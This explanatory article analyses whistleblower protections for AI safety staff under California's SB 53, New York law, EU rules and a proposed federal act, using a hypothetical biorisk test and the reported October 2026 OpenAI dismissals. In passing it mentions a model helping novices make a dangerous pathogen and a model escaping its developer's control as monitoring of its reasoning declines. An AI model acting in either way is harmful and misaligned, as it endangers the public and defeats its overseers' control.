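SB 53 protects an employee's reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Employees can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. A developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents these reports. An agreement like OpenAI's old one would therefore be unlawful if it stopped a safety researcher from contacting the attorney general, but SB 53 does not forbid a clause against criticising the company in a newspaper.

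The larger developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. Employees may use it if they believe in good faith that they have something to report, a lower standard than reasonable cause. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report.

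If a developer retaliates, the employee can sue under the same "contributing factor" test as in Trevor Murray's case against UBS. Under that test, the company has to prove that it had legitimate, independent reasons for its actions. A judge can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

The employee can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues, such as one suspending a dismissal. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees, and the company cannot put the order on hold by appealing. This could be the most valuable remedy, because a safety researcher who returned to work after a case as long as Murray's would find that the model she worried about was no longer in use.

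In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### One failed test, reported four times

Suppose a researcher's job is to test models for biological risks. A new model fails her test by helping novices through the hardest steps of making a dangerous pathogen, and the company plans to release it next week. She reports the result to her manager, who does nothing. She then tells a director, an outside evaluator and finally a journalist.

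| She tells | Does SB 53 protect the report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes | The manager has authority over her |
| A director | Probably | The board oversees the company, but the law does not list directors as recipients |
| An outside evaluator | No | An evaluator is a private organisation with no authority over her |
| A journalist | No | The law does not cover disclosures to the press |

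The director is the uncertain case, because boards usually act as a group and a company could argue that one director has no authority over an individual researcher. A court might well reject that argument, since the board can overrule everyone who has authority over the researcher. The researcher could avoid the problem by using the anonymous channel, but the directors might not see her report until the next quarterly update, long after the release.

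Her report to the manager stays protected whatever she does next. But if the company fires her after the newspaper article, it will say it did so because she leaked confidential test results, and the law allows that kind of independent reason. She could go to the attorney general instead of the journalist and remain protected.

In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, gives a similar account of California law. Bullock knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thinks there probably should not be one. One good reason for that view is that a transcript of the failed biology test could itself be dangerous, and a private group has no public duty to keep it secret. However, the attorney general's lawyers may be unable to judge such a test in a week, while a specialist evaluator could.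 The 2024 open letter proposed a sensible compromise, a designated independent organisation with the right expertise. California could add such an organisation to the list of protected recipients and require it to keep disclosures confidential.

If the company had assigned the researcher to brief the evaluator, the conversation would be part of her job, and she would not need a whistleblower law to justify it. She would instead need to show what the company had authorised her to share. Tomek Korbak says he was in this position at OpenAI.

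### Whether SB 53 covers the October dismissals

OpenAI fired Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, according to NPR. Each would need to prove more than that to win a claim under SB 53.

Wang, Balesni and Korbak would probably qualify as covered employees. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, and Balesni worked on tests for misalignment. According to Korbak and colleagues, Korbak helped find out why the written reasoning of models like Astra had become harder to monitor. OpenAI could argue that some of this work was research and not responsibility for managing incidents, but a court would have to read the law very narrowly to exclude all three.

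Each would then have to identify a report that the law protects. The information they shared with outside researchers would not count, whatever it contained. Korbak would have a much better case if, for example, he had told a manager that the decline in monitorability could let a model escape OpenAI's control and cause a catastrophe. Balesni discussed commitments between AI companies with directors and executives, but a policy proposal counts as a report of a danger only if it also describes the danger. Speaking out in general, such as by signing a petition to slow AI development, would not be enough either.

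Next, they would have to show that the protected report contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway over the information. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the material concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If they sent such details to people who didn't need them, OpenAI's defence would be fairly strong.

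Nolan concludes that, based on what was known in early October, the three would probably not qualify for whistleblower protection. That is right about the sharing itself, but an unprotected disclosure does not cancel an earlier protected one. The outcome therefore depends on what they had reported inside the company, and almost none of that is public.

### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. It resembles SB 53 in many ways but has no whistleblower section, so employees there rely on the state's general Labor Law. The Labor Law is broader than SB 53 in one respect, because it protects reports of any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum of 50 victims.

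| | California's SB 53 | New York's Labor Law | EU rules | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Safety staff at frontier developers | Employees, former employees and contractors | Workers, former workers, contractors and others | Employees, former employees and contractors |
| Subject of the report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of law and dangers to public health or safety | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Breaches of federal law on AI, security weaknesses and failure to respond to serious dangers |
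| Recipients outside the company | Attorney general and federal authorities | Public bodies | Authorities and, in some cases, the public | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 | Not passed |

The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an encrypted online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. The office can use the tool to ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report.

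The Directive protects only reports of breaches, but it may not leave the same gap as older American law. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so releasing a model without doing so could itself be a breach. The Directive also gives more protection than American law to people who go public. It covers them if the authorities fail to act on a report in time, usually within three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. A researcher in Paris might therefore have protection for the fourth conversation in the example, while one in San Francisco would not. An American employee of an American company would have difficulty using the Directive, because it works through the national laws of EU countries.

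Senator Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to AIWI, the bill would make contracts unenforceable where they restrict protected reports, let employees take claims to open court instead of private arbitration, and provide double back pay. It would protect someone who reports that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a serious danger, even if the danger broke no law. The two employees who complained about monitoring at OpenAI were in a similar situation. Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged lawmakers to expand the proposals before them.

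None of these laws would protect the researcher simply for sending a test result to an organisation like METR. European law comes closest, but its exception for public disclosure is meant for cases where the authorities have failed or the danger is urgent.

### What thirty famous cases can show

Lawmakers designing these protections have little evidence about AI employees. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowing in other industries. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews and news reports to record 58 details about each case.

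Between 17 and 20 of the 30 whistleblowers (57% to 67%) faced retaliation. The figure is a range because the evidence was unclear in some cases. Employers unjustly dismissed 20% to 30% of the whistleblowers, and 43% to 57% suffered career damage. Half made their first report inside the organisation and half outside it, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider.

These percentages are not a reliable estimate of the risk to an ordinary employee. The lists contain famous people whose reports succeeded, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. Neither list would include an employee whose manager quietly fixed the problem or one whom everybody ignored. Retaliation also makes a case more newsworthy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 whistleblowers suffer retaliation, and that 6% of those 200 become famous but only 1% of the other 800 do. The famous group would contain 12 people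 who suffered retaliation and eight who did not. A researcher studying only that group would find a retaliation rate of 60%, when the true rate is 20%.

Beri and Baker argue that their sample is useful because some of its patterns match other research, including the study of drug-company whistleblowers by Kesselheim and colleagues. This is weak support because everyone in the drug study had won a settlement. The sample is also small, so chance could move the retaliation rate by about 18 percentage points in either direction. In addition, 43% of the organisations were government bodies, many of them intelligence agencies, which can prosecute people who leak secrets.

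The whistleblowers' reasons for hesitating may also apply at AI companies. Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43% of them, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. Because these people spoke up anyway, both concerns may be more common among those who stayed silent. SB 53 does much more to address the fear of retaliation than the doubt that a report will lead to action.

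Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty, perhaps more than the 10% to 30% that the SEC pays. SB 53 offers no reward. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000 per violation, far less than the equity Kokotajlo was prepared to lose. California would have to raise the penalties before a share of them could compensate a senior AI researcher for a lost career.

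AIWI's *Case Studies* covers six named and 16 anonymous cases at AI and technology companies. Four of the named cases began with an internal report and later went outside the company. In one of these, Shane Jones warned about harmful pictures from a Microsoft image generator. AIWI reports that all six named cases affected the company, but it counts public scrutiny as an effect and would have trouble finding cases that drew none. It did not ask the companies for their side.

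### Company policies compared with the law

OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024 and revised it in January 2026, as SB 53 took effect. The policy covers more people and more concerns than SB 53 does. Any employee may raise a concern about AI safety, the law or company rules, so a worry about a sycophantic model would qualify, though SB 53 would not cover it. In its announcement of the revision, OpenAI (2026) also confirms that staff may report to government bodies, including the SEC and California's attorney general.

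The policy prohibits retaliation, but AIWI warns that its protections may not be legally binding, so employees may be unable to enforce them. The group also found no clear separation between the people who investigate concerns and the company's lawyers, personnel staff and executives. It worries that OpenAI could use the confidentiality of legal advice to withhold an investigation's findings from an employee who sues.

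OpenAI's description of how it handles reports promises less than the law requires. OpenAI says its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and that "certain issues" may go to the board's Audit Committee. SB 53 requires that reports made through the anonymous channel it mandates be shared with directors. The Audit Committee is also an odd place to send a warning about a model, since OpenAI has a separate Safety and Security Committee with the authority to delay a release. OpenAI may send such warnings there in practice, but it should tell staff whether it does.

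The policy also forbids employees to reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. This is reasonable because rivals and hostile governments are trying to steal the company's work. But researchers who work with outside evaluators also need a clear rule on sharing, like the one the three dismissed employees asked for.

According to AIWI, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy in January 2026, although Anthropic had shared details of its own policy and promised to publish it. Drew suggests in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that the two companies' changes could pressure others to follow.

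The *AI Safety Index*, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, scores companies on whether their confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements allow safety warnings. Anthropic received 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that its agreements cannot prevent such warnings. OpenAI and Google scored 7, while Meta and Elon Musk's xAI scored zero. A zero means the company had disclosed no such protection, not necessarily that it silences people. Since January, SB 53 has required frontier developers in California to let covered employees make protected reports, even if the developer has never published a policy. Developers must also tell these employees about their rights, either through a workplace notice or in writing every year. A safety researcher at a company that scored zero may therefore have more protection than the score suggests.

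### What the company must do with a report

The whistleblower section of SB 53 can protect a person who gives a warning without requiring the developer to act on it. In the example, the developer could send the researcher a monthly message saying that it had reviewed her test and would take no action, and send the directors the same reply at the end of the quarter. It would have met its duties under that section, and it could release the model in the meantime.

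The timing makes this a practical problem. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have reached its highest level of cyber danger. A researcher who filed a report on the day of the announcement might have received no update before the release, and the directors might not have heard from her for another two months.

Other parts of SB 53 do require companies to act. A large developer must follow its own framework, so if the framework requires a halt at a risk threshold, releasing a model beyond that threshold would be illegal. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes it harder for a company to tell the public that a model is safe when its own test results show otherwise.

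Only the attorney general can sue over such violations. The maximum penalty of $1 million is about what OpenAI earned every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. A company will not delay an important model to avoid a fine of that size, though it might do so to avoid being sued and having its documents revealed.

An official who receives a warning can at least demand answers that an employee cannot. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena around the start of October as part of an inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents, Nolan reports. By contrast, the 20 House Democrats who wrote to Altman later that month could only make a request. They wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on model development until independent oversight existed, according to Constantin. No whistleblower law would have forced the company to agree, even if an employee had made the same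 request with full legal protection.

From January 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish an annual, anonymised report on the warnings received from covered employees. The report does not have to cover warnings that stayed inside the companies, or say whether any company changed a release because of a warning.
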